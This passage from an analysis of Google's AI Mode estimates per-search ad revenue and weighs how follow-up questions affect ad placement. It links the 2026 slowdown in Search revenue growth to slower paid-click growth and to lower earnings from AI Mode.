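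Google earned $63.35 billion from search in the third quarter, or about 5 cents per search, again assuming five trillion searches a year. This estimate is rough because the revenue includes some ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. If only a fifth of searches show ads, those earn about 25 cents each, and losing one would cost Google as much as writing more than fifty overviews at list prices. Google's profits therefore depend much more on which searches AI Mode replaces than on which model writes the answers.

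### Does a follow-up add an ad or remove one?

In the sleep example, the question about heart rate during deep sleep would probably not have shown an ad in ordinary search either, so Google probably loses no ad revenue by answering it in AI Mode. But "Which smart ring is best under $200" could bring up a row of products and several text ads on an ordinary results page, while in AI Mode it might get one ad below the answer, or none.

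The earlier formula for website clicks also works for revenue. Suppose an AI Mode search earns 2 cents and an ordinary one earns 5 cents. The 2 cents is invented, because Google hasn't disclosed the gap. Ignoring the cost of the answers, Google gains from the follow-up link if fewer than 40% of follow-ups replace an ordinary search (2 ÷ 5). Google and publishers would both like follow-ups to be questions people wouldn't otherwise have asked.

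On its October 2025 earnings call, Google told investors that AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasing queries, including commercial ones, which created more chances to sell ads, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. This claim is about the number of chances, not how much Google earns from each one.

Earnings per query may also understate what AI Mode is worth to Google. Someone could compare smart rings in AI Mode without seeing an ad, then search for the chosen ring by name and click an ad on the ordinary results page. Google would record that click as ordinary search revenue. But AI Mode could equally replace several earlier searches that would have shown ads. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked in April whether AI tools were shortening the path to a purchase and how much of Search's strength came from that. Schindler talked about the growth in queries and gave no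 figure.

### Revenue since January

Search revenue grew faster in the quarter of the January launch, then slowed:

| Quarter | Growth in Search revenue over a year earlier |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 15% |
| October to December 2025 | 17% |
| January to March 2026 | 19% |
| April to June 2026 | 17% |
| July to September 2026 | 12% |

Exchange rates inflated the first-quarter peak, adding three percentage points to Alphabet's total growth. The company expected them to add only about one point in the second quarter. The first quarter's high growth is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 or the follow-up link made money.

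In October, Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason for the slowdown (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Alphabet reported the negative free cash flow in the same results, so investors may have been reacting to the spending as much as to AI Mode.

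Nobody outside Google has measured what an AI Mode search earns, but the quarterly filing supports Google's explanation to some extent. Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the average price per click rose 4% in both periods. The third-quarter increases together give revenue growth of about 12%, which matches the reported figure. The slowdown therefore came from slower growth in ad clicks, not from their price. Pichai had reported unusually fast growth in queries for the same quarter. Queries could have grown faster than ad clicks because people were moving to pages with fewer ads, or because short replies were counted as queries.

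AI Mode is probably too small to explain the whole five-point fall in growth between the second quarter and the third. It made up 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data. If each AI Mode search had replaced an ordinary search of average value and earned 2 cents instead of 5, Google would have lost about 4% of its Search revenue, and part of that loss would already have shown in earlier quarters. The loss would be larger if Similarweb missed much app use, and smaller if many follow-ups were additional searches.

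On 30 October, a user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's search box in one browser session, and some news sites took this as a sign that Google was retreating from AI Mode. Rijo points out that nobody else had reported it and that AI Mode still worked in the user's other sessions. Google was expanding its AI Mode ads that same week, which suggests that it intends to close the gap by selling more ads there.
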